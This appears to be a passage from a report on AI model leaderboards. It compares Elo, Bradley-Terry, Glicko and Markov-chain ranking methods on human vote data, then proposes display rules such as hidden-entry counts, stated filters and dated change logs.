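Operators that collect votes also choose the method that turns them into a ranking. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared four such methods on two sets of human votes. The Arena set had 244,978 battles between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 battles between 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

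Arena has used two of the methods, Elo and Bradley-Terry. The third, Glicko, extends Elo by recording how uncertain each rating is, and it gives less weight to results against opponents with uncertain ratings. The fourth uses a Markov chain, in which hypothetical walkers move between models and usually go to the winner of each battle. Models rank higher the more time the walkers spend on them.

For the first test, the researchers found every case in which one model won most of its battles against a second, and the second won most of its battles against a third. They checked whether each method ranked the three in that order. They then held back a quarter of the votes and measured how well each method predicted them, using an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

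| Method | Correct order, Arena | Correct order, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

They also tried 100 settings for each method with adjustable settings, and Elo's results varied most. Elo depends on the order of the votes and on a setting called $k$, which controls how far each result moves a rating. If two models start with equal ratings and each beats the other once, the winner of the second match ends up 3 points ahead with $k = 32$, but only 0.05 points ahead with $k = 4$. Averaging over many random orders reduces this effect, but some models' ranks were still unstable after 1,000 orders.

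The researchers therefore advise against Elo. They recommend Glicko for large sets of votes spread unevenly across models, and Bradley-Terry for most others. Michigan Engineering repeated this advice for a general audience in July 2025 and warned that Bradley-Terry can make a new model with few battles look too strong.

The case against Elo is convincing, but the case for replacing Bradley-Terry on Arena is weaker. Glicko predicted the held-back votes better, yet it put far fewer of the three-model groups in the correct order. Bradley-Terry's low prediction score is puzzling. Daynauth and colleagues attribute it partly to strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But the standard Bradley-Terry calculation sets scores so that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins in the data they are fitted to. With so many battles and a random quarter held back,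 its prediction for GPT-4 Turbo's total wins should have been close. The low score may come from how the test treated ties or individual pairs of models.

Since the study, Arena has started giving more weight to rare kinds of battles and requiring at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so new models are less likely to benefit from a few lucky wins.

The choice of ranking method matters most when the votes are uneven. Rankings from any two methods had a correlation of at least 0.89 on SLAM, while the correlations on Arena ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. Rankings by plain win rate, which Jung and colleagues' interface uses, had a correlation of 0.91 with Bradley-Terry rankings on Arena's votes. Readers of an interactive leaderboard could therefore see a model rise partly because it had faced weaker opponents on the topics they selected.

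### Display rules

Several of the failures in earlier sections would have been easier to notice if the page had displayed its settings. The simplest addition is a count of hidden entries, an idea inferred from these cases rather than proposed in the studies above. With the February 2026 scores, SWE-bench's open-source view could have displayed "4 of 13 entries shown. Best hidden entry: 76.8%." Visitors would have known that MiniMax M2.5, with 75.8%, led only the open models. When the filter broke, the same line above the "Proprietary only" table would have shown that no entries were hidden, a clue that the site had labelled every model as proprietary.

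A count does not explain why entries are missing, so the page should also state the active filters beside its title, where a screenshot is likely to include them. Zhao and colleagues offer some support for stating the filters, since they reported CanAiCode's unexplained "best result only" option as a defect. The placement beside the title is this report's inference. ARC Prize already states its $10,000 limit under its chart, although it has published results from runs that cost more. If the software generated the statement from the active filters, it would always match them.

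Links that preserve settings would help people check a claim. Sonar had to explain in a footnote how to find the SWE-bench view in which it ranked first, but a link could have opened it directly. This proposal is also an inference, though parts of it are in use. The address that Hugging Face uses to load Artificial Analysis' table includes a setting for retired models, and a volunteer's browser script creates links to a chosen set of models on the same site. The link should also record the date of the data, because a live table may have a different leader a month later.

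Operators should also keep a dated log of changes to the default view. Without one, readers cannot easily tell whether a model rose because it improved or because the operator changed a setting. MTEB's maintainers, for example, said they had replaced their zero-shot filter but did not say which setting became the new default. Singh and colleagues asked for regular reports on tests and model retirements. Extending that request to default settings is this report's inference.

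Arena has kept such a log since July 2025, and some entries are detailed. On 12 October 2026 it explained a change to one of its scores for AI agents. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. The new one counts failures per command. Arena warned that many models had moved, but did not list them in the entry.

Arena states in its policy that it logs every update to its method, but the log has no entry for the November 2025 change that replaced shared ranks with a unique rank for each model. That change removed the visible ties at the top of the table. The most useful entry for such a change would show the leading models under the old and new rules on the same votes, as LMSYS did when it introduced style control.
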